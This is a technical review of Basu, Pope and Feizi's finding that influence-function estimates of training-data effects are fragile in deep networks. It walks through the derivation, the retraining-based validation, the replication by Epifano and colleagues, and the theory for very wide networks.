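# Basu, Pope and Feizi's claim that influence functions are fragile in deep networks

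## What do influence functions estimate, and how is the estimate checked?

Influence functions trace a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. They estimate how the model's parameters would change if a given training example counted slightly more or slightly less in training. They also estimate the resulting change in the model's loss on a chosen test point, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer. Deleting an example and retraining shows what it contributes, but doing this for each of n examples takes n further training runs. Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation on the existing model.

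Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad observations can distort a result. According to the timeline in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023), Frank Hampel formalized the "influence curve" in 1974 as a measure of sensitivity to infinitesimal contamination of the data. R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related tools for finding the observations that dominate a regression, using datasets with as few as 24 data points. Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In one demonstration, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset and found that checking emails in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first. Researchers now apply influence functions to language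 models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, or word pieces.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining on only one small neural network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made the comparison on a range of larger networks and concluded that the estimates often fail on them. By "fragile" they meant that the estimates' accuracy depends heavily on the architecture, the training settings and the test point. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had used the word differently, to describe explanations that change when someone alters the input imperceptibly.

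### Deriving the formula

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, θ for the parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ̂(ε), the minimizer of R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

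This equation holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The negative gradient is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the training loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient produces a large change.

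The loss on a test point depends on ε only through the parameters, so the chain rule multiplies this result by the test point's own gradient. Removal needs one more step. Each example has weight 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n, and multiplying the slope by −1/n flips its sign. With g for the gradient of the loss on z and gₜ for the gradient on the test point, both at θ̂, the four quantities are:

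| | Parameters | Loss on the test point |
|---|---|---|
| Up-weighting z (change per unit of weight) | −H⁻¹g | −gₜᵀH⁻¹g |
| Removing z (estimated total change) | +(1/n)H⁻¹g | +(1/n)gₜᵀH⁻¹g |

A positive value for up-weighting z means that giving z more weight raises the test loss, so z harms that prediction, whereas a positive value for removing z means that z was helpful. Papers differ in which version they call "influence"; Sindlinger and colleagues use the removal sign and point out that Koh and Liang use the opposite one. Basu and colleagues define influence with the minus sign and then write that dividing it by n gives the change in test loss on removal, which reverses the sign. The error seems limited to their description, because in their appendix they compute a dot product without the minus sign, as removal requires.

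For a network with p parameters and n training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is too many when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang therefore compute only the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹gₜ, once for each test point, and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. They approximate H⁻¹gₜ either with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver, or with a faster stochastic method that samples the curvature of individual training examples.

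### A regression with one parameter

A small example shows how accurate the approximation is when every assumption holds. A model with a single parameter θ is fit to three training points using the loss ½(y − θ)². The inputs are all 1, and the targets are 1, 1 and 2. The best fit is the mean of the targets, 4/3. Without the third point it is 1, so the true effect of removing that point is −0.333.

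The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the third point's loss is 4/3 − 2 = −2/3, so the estimated effect of removal is (1/3)(−2/3) = −0.222. This estimate has the right sign but is a third too small, because removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, while the formula keeps the Hessian of the full dataset. The exact response to an extra weight ε is the curve θ̂(ε) = (4/3 + 2ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0, extended to ε = −1/3. The difference between the curve and the tangent at that point is the linearization error, which Basu and colleagues call the Taylor gap.

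Removing a point with target y from n points changes the mean by (mean − y)/(n − 1), while the influence function estimates the change as (mean − y)/n. The true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. This ratio is 1.5 for three points and about 1.01 for a hundred, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

Estimating the change in test loss adds a second approximation, because the formula treats the loss as linear in θ when it is curved. For a test point with target 1, removing the third training point lowers the loss from 0.056 to zero. The formula predicts a fall of 0.074, which is too large even though the estimated parameter change was too small.

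The ratio n/(n − 1) depends on all the inputs being equal. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives the general rule for linear regression: the true effect on a prediction is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. In the toy regression, every point has leverage 1/n, so the multiplier is n/(n − 1). An outlier can have leverage close to 1 even in a large dataset, and the influence function then badly understates its effect. In one of the paper's examples, the point with the highest influence score is not the point whose removal changes the prediction most. The common description of influence functions as accurate for linear models therefore needs some qualification.

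### What convexity guarantees

The derivation assumed that θ̂(ε) exists and changes smoothly with ε, and that the Hessian is invertible there. Koh and Liang guarantee this by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, with a positive definite Hessian. A strictly convex function curves upward like a bowl and has at most one minimum, so training to convergence reaches the same parameters from any starting point, and "the model trained without z" refers to a single set of parameters. Positive definite means that all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, are above zero. This condition is slightly stronger than strict convexity, since a strictly convex function such as θ⁴ can have zero curvature at its minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared parameters meets both conditions.

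The influence formula requires an invertible Hessian, which neural networks generally do not have. A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose it predicts the product ab, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The fit is perfect at a = b = 1, where all four entries of the Hessian are 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to raising a and b together, which worsens the fit. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged to second order because the settings with ab = 1 form a curve of perfect fits (a = 2 and b = ½ is another). A matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, so the influence formula is undefined.

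Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the parameters, can repair this. Adding 0.05(a² + b²) to the loss moves the minimum to a = b ≈ 0.95, where the model predicts 0.9 and the eigenvalues of the new Hessian are 0.2 and 1.8. Both are positive, so the formula works again. The loss is still not convex, since one eigenvalue is −0.9 at a = b = 0. The trained model is also not unique, because a = b ≈ −0.95 is an equally good minimum.

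Damping adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian when someone computes influence, after training has finished, so it doesn't change the trained model. With damping of 0.1, the toy model stays at a = b = 1 and still predicts 1, but the eigenvalues used in the calculation change from 0 and 2 to 0.1 and 2.1. The estimate therefore no longer matches the loss that training minimized. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that it corresponds to retraining with an added penalty for moving away from the current parameters. The paper extends this idea into a different target for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function.

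Damping matters more where the curvature is small. Along a direction with eigenvalue h, the formula divides by h plus the damping instead of by h alone. Damping of 0.01 hardly affects the estimated movement where the eigenvalue is 10, but shrinks it elevenfold where the eigenvalue is 0.001. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call damping problematic to tune, since there may be no true answer to tune it against, and too small a value can make the computation diverge. Leaving damping out is often impossible because, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, practitioners usually stop training before full convergence, and the Hessian at that point often has zero or negative eigenvalues.

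### Checking the estimate against retraining

With the guarantees gone, whether the formula still predicts anything useful in a network is an empirical matter. The standard check has four steps:

1. Train a model and choose a test point, often the one with the highest loss or one that the model gets wrong.
2. Compute the influence of every training example on that test point, and choose some examples to remove, usually a few dozen or a few hundred with the largest scores.
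3. Remove one of them, retrain, and record how much the loss on the test point changes. Put the example back and repeat with the next. This is leave-one-out retraining, and its results serve as the ground truth.
4. Correlate the estimated changes with the true ones.

Estimated changes are checked against true ones using Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, or Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. Basu and colleagues report both but often prefer Spearman, arguing that users mostly want influential examples in the right order. Both correlations equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they also equal 1 when every estimate is off by the same positive factor. In the one-parameter regression, for example, every estimated parameter change is two-thirds of the true one, and both correlations are still exactly 1. The order can be wrong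 only when this factor differs between examples, as it does when leverage varies.

Koh and Liang ran this check on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For logistic regression with 55,000 training examples, the predicted and actual changes matched closely across the 500 most influential points. They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the data. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential points. That is strong given that the method assumes convergence and a positive definite Hessian, but it comes from one very small network and from the points whose effects should be easiest to detect.

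The ground truth also has weaknesses. A single example carries little weight. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that removing one changes the weighting by about 1/150 in Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and by about 1/60,000 in the full MNIST. Two training runs on identical data can also differ because of random starting values and the random order of examples. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but by the scaling that Hammoudeh and Lowd give, halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many models.

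The result can also depend on where retraining begins. A cold start trains again from initial parameters, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask what a model would have been like without some example. A warm start continues from the parameters already trained and takes much less compute. Both end at the same point in a strongly convex problem, one whose curvature stays above some positive minimum everywhere. They can end at different points in the model that predicts ab, without weight decay. Gradient descent in small steps from a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, while from a = 2 and b = 0 it ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Influence functions describe small movements around the trained parameters, so, as Bae and colleagues argue, they correspond more naturally to warm starts.

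If the first training run stopped early, part of the change measured after a warm start comes from the extra training and would have happened with no example removed. Koh and Liang show that, to a first approximation, this extra shift is the same whichever example is removed. A shift common to all the removals doesn't affect a correlation, so the check can still work when training was somewhat unfinished, provided that the shift varies little from run to run. Basu and colleagues used warm starts for their ground truth and reported that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations.

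## What did Basu, Pope and Feizi find?

An influence estimate can disagree with retraining for several reasons. The solver may compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product inaccurately, the straight-line approximation may be poor, or retraining may end at a different minimum. Basu and colleagues therefore removed solver error by starting with networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, then moved in stages to a network trained on 1.2 million images.

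### Iris, with an exact Hessian

They trained small feed-forward networks on Iris for 60,000 steps of gradient descent, and retrained for 7,500 steps after each removal. They chose the test point with the highest loss and compared estimates with ground truth over the most influential sixth of the training points, at most 25 flowers.

In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The two cases also differed in damping, because the Hessian had no inverse without weight decay and Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to make it invertible. For every training example, they also compared the length of the estimated parameter change with that of the true one, and found a much larger mismatch without weight decay. They attributed this to a larger linearization error. The damping may have contributed, since it multiplies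 any gradient along a direction with no curvature by 1,000.

Influence estimates were worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layer rose from 8 to 50 units, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell with depth and was much lower by eight layers. Epifano and colleagues, who later failed to reproduce either effect, note that the original experiments included no statistical tests.

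To explain the effect of depth, Basu and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which rose steadily as they added layers. Over the same range, the rank correlation between the lengths of the true and estimated parameter changes fell, with an especially large gap beyond five layers. Their account is that deeper networks have more sharply curved losses, which a straight line approximates less well. For the loss on a test point this follows from the next term of the Taylor series. If the parameters change by Δθ and Hₜ is the Hessian of the test point's loss, the linear formula omits approximately

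½ ΔθᵀHₜΔθ,

which grows with the curvature when Δθ stays the same.

But Δθ does not generally stay the same, because high curvature also makes the parameters move less. In the one-parameter regression of the previous section, multiplying the loss by ten makes the curvature ten times larger but leaves both the true and the estimated parameter changes unchanged. The estimate is inaccurate when the curvature itself changes, either because the removed example's contribution is lost or because the parameters move to a region where the loss curves differently. The largest eigenvalue doesn't measure these changes. Comparing lengths is also a loose test, since an estimated change with the right length but the wrong direction would count as agreement. The Iris results therefore show that curvature and error rise together, but not that one causes the other.

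### The error from the solver

Iris also allowed a direct test of stochastic estimation, the approximate solver that large networks require. The solver starts from a rough guess at the inverse Hessian, the identity matrix, and improves it by repeating

new estimate = I + (I − H) × old estimate,

with the curvature of one randomly drawn training example standing in for H at each step. With a single parameter and a curvature of 0.5, the estimates run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the correct value of 2. With a curvature of 3 they run 1, −1, 3, −5 and never settle. Users avoid this by scaling the loss down until its curvature is small enough, but scaling also shrinks the curvatures that were already small, and there the method is slow. At a curvature of 0.001, a thousand repetitions reach only about 63% of the correct value.

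At every depth that Basu and colleagues tried, stochastic estimates agreed less well with retraining than estimates from the exact Hessian did, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. A rising top eigenvalue could explain this, because it forces more scaling. They used stochastic estimation for their large networks, so a low correlation there combines the solver's error with any error in the influence function itself, and the experiments cannot separate the two. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), which systematically compares several such approximations, still describes solver error as underexplored.

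### A small convolutional network on MNIST

The next experiment closely followed one by Koh and Liang, using the same small convolutional network and a tenth of MNIST. Basu and colleagues trained the network with weight decay of 0.001 and retrained it for 30,000 steps after each removal. For each of several high-loss test points, they compared the estimated and true effects of removing each of the 100 most influential training examples.

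The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 for one test point to 0.38 for another, even though the model, training data and solver were the same. A researcher who checked only one test point could therefore have found either a strong or a weak correlation. A separate check used eight test points, two each at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of test loss, and gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

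The correlations also depended on which training examples were chosen. When Basu and colleagues replaced the 100 most influential examples with 100 from around the 30th percentile of influence scores, the correlations dropped sharply. In the appendix, they compared the most and least influential examples in samples of different sizes and again found good agreement only for the most influential.

Poor estimates are one possible reason, but noise in the ground truth would have the same effect. Suppose that the true effects of removal have standard deviation s across the chosen examples, and that retraining adds independent noise with standard deviation t. Even a perfect estimate would then have a Pearson correlation of only

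s / √(s² + t²)

with the measured effects. This is 0.71 when s equals t, and 0.10 when s is a tenth of t. Examples with similar, low scores probably have a small s, so a low correlation among them is weak evidence against the estimates. In practice the failure may also matter less, because people mostly use influence functions to find the examples at the top of the ranking.

Without weight decay, estimates for this network were poor at every test point, whichever training examples Basu and colleagues compared. But correlations began to fall once the weight decay factor exceeded 0.01. In another appendix experiment, raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. The best amount evidently depends on the setting, and a user without retrained models to compare against has no direct way to find it.

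Changing the random starting values had less effect, and the correlations varied little for both the small network and LeNet, an early convolutional network that had 44,000 parameters in this study. Training LeNet with four different optimizers gave a Pearson correlation of 0.72 ± 0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11.

### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Basu and colleagues then compared six architectures on the full MNIST dataset and five of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They left out the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 because it classified the photographs too poorly. The larger networks came from two standard families, VGG and ResNet, whose names include a number for their depth. For each network, they took the test points with the highest and median loss, selected the 40 most influential training examples for each point,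 and retrained for 6% of the original number of steps. Where they used weight decay, they set it to 0.001.

The Spearman correlations for the highest-loss test point were as follows:

| Architecture | MNIST, with decay | MNIST, without decay | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
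| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST with weight decay, the rank correlation falls from 0.87 in the small network to 0.22 in ResNet-50. Basu and colleagues describe a consistent decline with depth, but the values in the bottom half of the column are too uncertain to rank those networks. Two unrelated orderings of 40 examples have a correlation between about -0.31 and 0.31 95% of the time, and the last three values are all below 0.31. The Pearson correlations don't decline consistently either, since ResNet-18 scored 0.49 while the shallower VGG networks scored 0.34 and 0.32.

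Besides depth, the networks in the table differ in their number of parameters and in their design. ResNets, unlike VGG networks, have shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of the layers. Any of these differences could affect the estimates. The table is good evidence that influence functions can work well on one small network and badly on larger ones, but it doesn't show that depth is responsible.

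Weight decay improved the correlations for only some networks on CIFAR-10. LeNet and ResNet-50 had lower correlations without it, as on MNIST, but VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 had higher ones. For ResNet-18, the Spearman correlation was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it, and the Pearson correlation was 0.72 without it and 0.64 with it. In the abstract, Basu and colleagues write that weight decay is important "for certain network architectures and datasets", which is compatible with these results but omits that three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

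These reversals are uncertain. Each number comes from one test point and 40 training examples, and under a standard approximate test even the gap for ResNet-18 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only two of the table's eleven comparisons between training with and without weight decay are significant by that test, those for the small network on MNIST and LeNet on CIFAR-10. Both involve small networks and favour weight decay. For the larger networks, there are too few data to tell whether weight decay helps or harms.

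The correlations also changed with the test point. At the median-loss test point on MNIST, with weight decay, only the small network still had a high Spearman correlation, at 0.82. LeNet's fell to 0.29, while ResNet-18's rose to 0.35. Basu and colleagues call the decrease on CIFAR-10 marginal for most networks. That description fits VGG13, which stayed at 0.63, better than LeNet, which fell from 0.69 to 0.46, or ResNet-50, which fell from 0.36 to 0.09.

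Basu, Pope and Feizi suggest that estimates were better on CIFAR-10 because a network of a given depth has less surplus capacity there than on MNIST, which would match the effect of width on Iris. They offer two hypotheses for the variation between architectures, but tested neither. The loss may have a different shape around each trained network, and each architecture may need its own amount of weight decay.

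### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on it with weight decay of 0.0005, from several initializations, and examined three test points with very high loss and two near the median. The correlations were poor for all five points. In a separate check over multiple test points, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation 0.11.

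For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. The model's top five predictions included the correct label for 92.302% of test images. They picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. For each, they calculated the influence of every training image, then retrained the model without each of the 50 most influential in turn. Each retraining lasted two epochs, or passes through the data, about 5% of the original training time. Both kinds of correlation were below 0.15 for both images.

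The ground truth was unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs with no image removed, overall accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The loss that fell must be the kit fox's, since the gila monster's started at only 0.081. Removing one of 1.2 million images is unlikely to change a loss by nearly as much as 0.679.

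Basu and colleagues observed high variability among their retrained models, which can lower the correlation in a way that a shift common to every run would not. They conjecture that incomplete convergence was part of the cause. As support, they report an average gradient length of 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. These figures are hard to interpret because they average the lengths of gradients from batches of 128 images, and a single batch's gradient need not be zero even at a perfect minimum. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues later traced much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in initialization and training.

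The ImageNet experiment therefore cannot show how accurate the influence estimates were. Bad estimates would produce correlations near zero, but so would good estimates compared against mostly random changes.

The images the method selected still often looked reasonable. For the kit fox, the most influential training images included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. For the gila monster, they included a banded gecko and a salamander, but also a stingray and a coral fungus. Basu and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model would have done without the data. A list of similar-looking animals is plausible, and a user could easily take it as confirmation that the method works, even though the method's estimates here had no measurable agreement with retraining.

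### Removing groups of examples

Basu and colleagues propose measuring the effect of removing many examples at once as a more reliable ground truth for very large models, because that effect should be large enough to stand out from the noise. But influence functions are an approximation meant for small changes, so removing a large group can make their estimates less accurate. In preliminary tests on Iris, estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, correlations across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

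These results make it harder to attribute the failures entirely to the tiny effect of a single example, although a larger linearization error may have replaced noise as a cause. Basu and colleagues left a full investigation to future work. A later paper, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), covers 100 removal groups for each of three models and reports both Spearman correlation and R², which penalizes estimates of the wrong size.

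### Whether the starting point of retraining mattered

These comparisons all depend on warm-start retraining being an acceptable substitute for retraining from scratch. To check this, Basu and colleagues measured the distance between the parameters that the two procedures produced, which was small. They also correlated the influence estimates with the ground truth from each procedure, and the correlations were similar.

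Basu, Pope and Feizi do not name the network when they discuss this check. It was probably small, since they call cold-start retraining computationally demanding even for moderately sized datasets and architectures. A small distance is also hard to judge, because removing one example may move the parameters even less. The similar correlations are more useful evidence, but they don't show that warm and cold starts would agree for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

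### What the authors concluded

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning are "fragile in general". They found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, such as the small convolutional network and LeNet, but often wrong in very deep and wide ones, such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the estimates were highly imprecise. They reported that accuracy depends strongly on weight decay, depth, width, architecture, stochastic estimation and the choice of test point, and they called for better estimators.

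Basu, Pope and Feizi attributed the effect of depth only "partially" to rising curvature, and wrote that curvature "possibly" sets an upper bound on the linearization error. They also acknowledged that the precise reasons for the differences between architectures were hard to establish. In his doctoral dissertation, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Applications with It* (2025), Basu concluded more narrowly that influence functions "can be fragile for large deep models" and that this limits their practical use.

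## Do the effects of depth, width and weight decay hold up?

Epifano and colleagues repeated Basu, Pope and Feizi's Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the accuracy of the estimates. They again found poor estimates in larger networks, but suspected that the fault lay in how researchers check influence functions, not in the functions themselves.

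### Repeating the Iris experiment

Epifano and colleagues varied the width of a single hidden layer in one set of networks and the number of hidden layers, each with five units, in the other. They trained and retrained each network for as long as in the original study. Besides weight decay, they tried stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from several points late in training, and Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value.

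They compared the Spearman correlations using analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. In the text they report p-values above 0.5 for every case, but in a figure caption they report only that p was above 0.05. Values above 0.5 would be quite consistent with no effect, while a value of 0.06 would be weak evidence of one.

The paper is also inconsistent about curvature. The text says the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose significantly with both width and depth, as Basu and colleagues had found for depth, but the figure caption reports no difference. If the text is right, curvature rose without any detectable fall in correlation, which would count against the idea that rising curvature explains the errors.

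Regularization did seem to help. Estimates were more accurate with weight decay and best in the Bayesian networks. Weight averaging helped mainly in networks trained without weight decay. Epifano and colleagues give no separate p-value for these improvements, but they are in the same direction as the original Iris result.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that depth and width have no effect, but 50 repeats should be enough to detect a large one. If the correlation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.06. The fall of 0.26 that Basu and colleagues reported with width is more than four times that. The test could have missed a smaller decline, partly because analysis of variance ignores the order of the network sizes and so is less sensitive to a steady trend.

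More seriously, the two studies may have measured different things. Epifano and colleagues say they computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and, on Iris, retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed and the usual classification loss, the last layer is a logistic regression on the outputs of the layer below. That problem is convex however deep or wide the rest of the network is, so influence functions should do well on it. Basu and colleagues say they used the exact Hessian of the network, whose loss can become less convex as layers are added.

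The replication may therefore have removed much of what makes depth and width matter. This is an inference from the published method; Epifano and colleagues attribute the different results to their repetitions and to flaws in the usual check. They also departed from Basu and colleagues' method by removing the 40 flowers with the highest training loss instead of the most influential ones, and they describe using a stochastic solver with damping of 0.01. Their result makes the original Iris trends doubtful, but doesn't refute them for influence computed over a whole network.

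### Larger networks

Epifano and colleagues then trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with regularization. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining for the 40 most influential training examples. The Spearman correlation between the two was significant only for the small network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Bayesian training no longer gave a significant advantage.

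On MNIST this supports the contrast that Basu and colleagues drew between small and large networks. On CIFAR-10 the influence estimates did worse in the replication than in the original, where they had done fairly well for LeNet and VGG13. Restricting influence to the last layer could again be responsible. If retraining changed every layer, the estimates would have left out most of the parameters that changed. The paper specifies last-layer retraining only for Iris, so this explanation is a guess.

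### Does the check itself produce the low scores?

Epifano and colleagues argue that Spearman correlation can be misleading. They show two networks, one trained on Iris and one on MNIST, that both have an "absolute" Spearman correlation of about 0.85. On Iris, the estimates follow the true effects closely apart from their scale, but on MNIST many are far off.

This can happen because Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values. If the estimated effects of four examples are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the true effects are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10, the Spearman correlation is 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.78. The MNIST example shows that Spearman correlation can make poor estimates look good, but it doesn't explain the low scores that Basu and colleagues reported for other estimates.

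Epifano and colleagues add that a higher estimated effect may not always go with a higher true effect, so the relation between the two may not be monotonic. If so, a low Spearman correlation is the correct result, at least for someone who wants to rank the training examples.

The low scores don't depend on using Spearman correlation. On MNIST with weight decay, Basu and colleagues also found low Pearson correlations for most of the deeper networks, down to 0.24 for ResNet-50 at the highest-loss test point. The choice of measure matters more for LeNet, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.51. This can happen when a few examples have large effects and the estimates put the others in the wrong order.

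Epifano and colleagues' objection to warm-start retraining is stronger, because unreliable retraining can lower the scores of good estimates. They tracked the loss on the test point during retraining and found that it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the model was leaving its original minimum. If the jumps differ from one removal to the next, they would make the ground truth noisy, as it was on ImageNet.

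However, the evidence from MNIST is thin. It is an example from one network, compared with an Iris network in which only the last layer could change. Epifano and colleagues did not compare warm starts with cold starts, and the jumps could also come from a learning rate that was too high for a network near a minimum. They acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where or why the procedure fails.

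They conclude that, because the validation is flawed, there is no evidence that explanations from influence functions are inaccurate. But flawed validation doesn't show that the explanations are accurate either. Their accuracy remains unknown for the networks where retraining is too noisy, and the flaw doesn't explain low correlations where retraining was stable.

### How precise were the original correlations?

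Fisher's transformation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in Basu and colleagues' main comparison of architectures. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n examples. With 40 examples behind each correlation, the 95% interval is z ± 0.32, which then has to be converted back into correlations. For the highest-loss test point on MNIST, with weight decay, the results are:

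| Architecture | Spearman correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

The difference between the small network and the deep networks holds up, because the small network's interval doesn't overlap with any of the others. It also holds at the median-loss test point, where the small network scored 0.82 (interval 0.68 to 0.90) and the next best, ResNet-18, scored 0.35 (0.04 to 0.60). The order among the deep networks does not hold up, because their intervals overlap almost completely. Even LeNet and ResNet-50 are not clearly different on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gap between those two (0.69 against 0.36) is borderline significant before correcting for the ten possible pairwise comparisons.

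These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula suits Pearson correlation better than Spearman, and it assumes the 40 examples are a random sample, but Basu and colleagues chose them for their high influence. It also leaves out variation between test points and training runs. On a tenth of MNIST, the small network's lowest score was 0.38, far below the interval in the table.

### What theory predicts for very wide networks

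Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied the question mathematically using the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks so wide that each parameter barely moves during training. The output of such a network is almost linear in its parameters, and training it is nearly equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. Here, two examples are similar if changing the parameters affects the network's output on both in similar ways.

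Kernel regression has an exact formula for the effect of leaving out one example, so it needs neither retraining nor a linear approximation. Zhang and Zhang proved that this formula's result comes arbitrarily close to the true effect in a two-layer network as the network's width grows. They tested it on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images from each dataset, by retraining without each of the 40 most influential images. As the width rose from 10,000 to 80,000 units, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.934 to 0.973 on MNIST and from 0.858 to 0.961 on CIFAR-10.

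The accuracy at these widths was found by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover them. The proof requires a width that grows with at least the eighth power of the number of training examples, which for 5,000 images is about 4 × 10²⁹ before including any other factors.

The classic influence function doesn't improve in the same way. In the kernel limit, its estimate for a training example is proportional to the trained model's error on that example, while the true effect of removing the example is roughly proportional to the error of a model trained without it. A weakly regularized model fits its training data almost perfectly, so its error on the example is close to zero even when the other model's error is large, and the classic estimate then misses most of the effect.

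Let λ be the strength of regularization and m the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples. Zhang and Zhang showed that, apart from a term that is usually small, the relative error of the classic estimate is at least

m / (m + λ).

If m is 1, the error is at least 10% when λ is 9, 50% when λ is 1, and 91% when λ is 0.1. The measured errors followed this bound well in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that varied λ from 1/16 to 16.

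The bound gives a reason why weight decay helps, but it concerns the size of the estimates, while a correlation falls only if the relative error differs between examples. The relative error does differ in kernel regression, because leverage distorts the classic estimate there as it does in linear regression. Zhang and Zhang also give an upper bound on the relative error that is larger for training examples from rarer groups, and they observed the same relationship on both datasets. These results explain how weak regularization could change the ranking of the estimates as well as their sizes.

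The theory does not directly contradict the decline with width on Iris, because the Iris networks were far narrower than those Zhang and Zhang studied, and the method that improved with width was the kernel-based calculation, not the one Basu and colleagues tested. The theory does show that the effect of removing a training example can still be predictable when a network has many parameters. Bae and colleagues likewise found less linearization error in wider networks, and no strong effect of depth.

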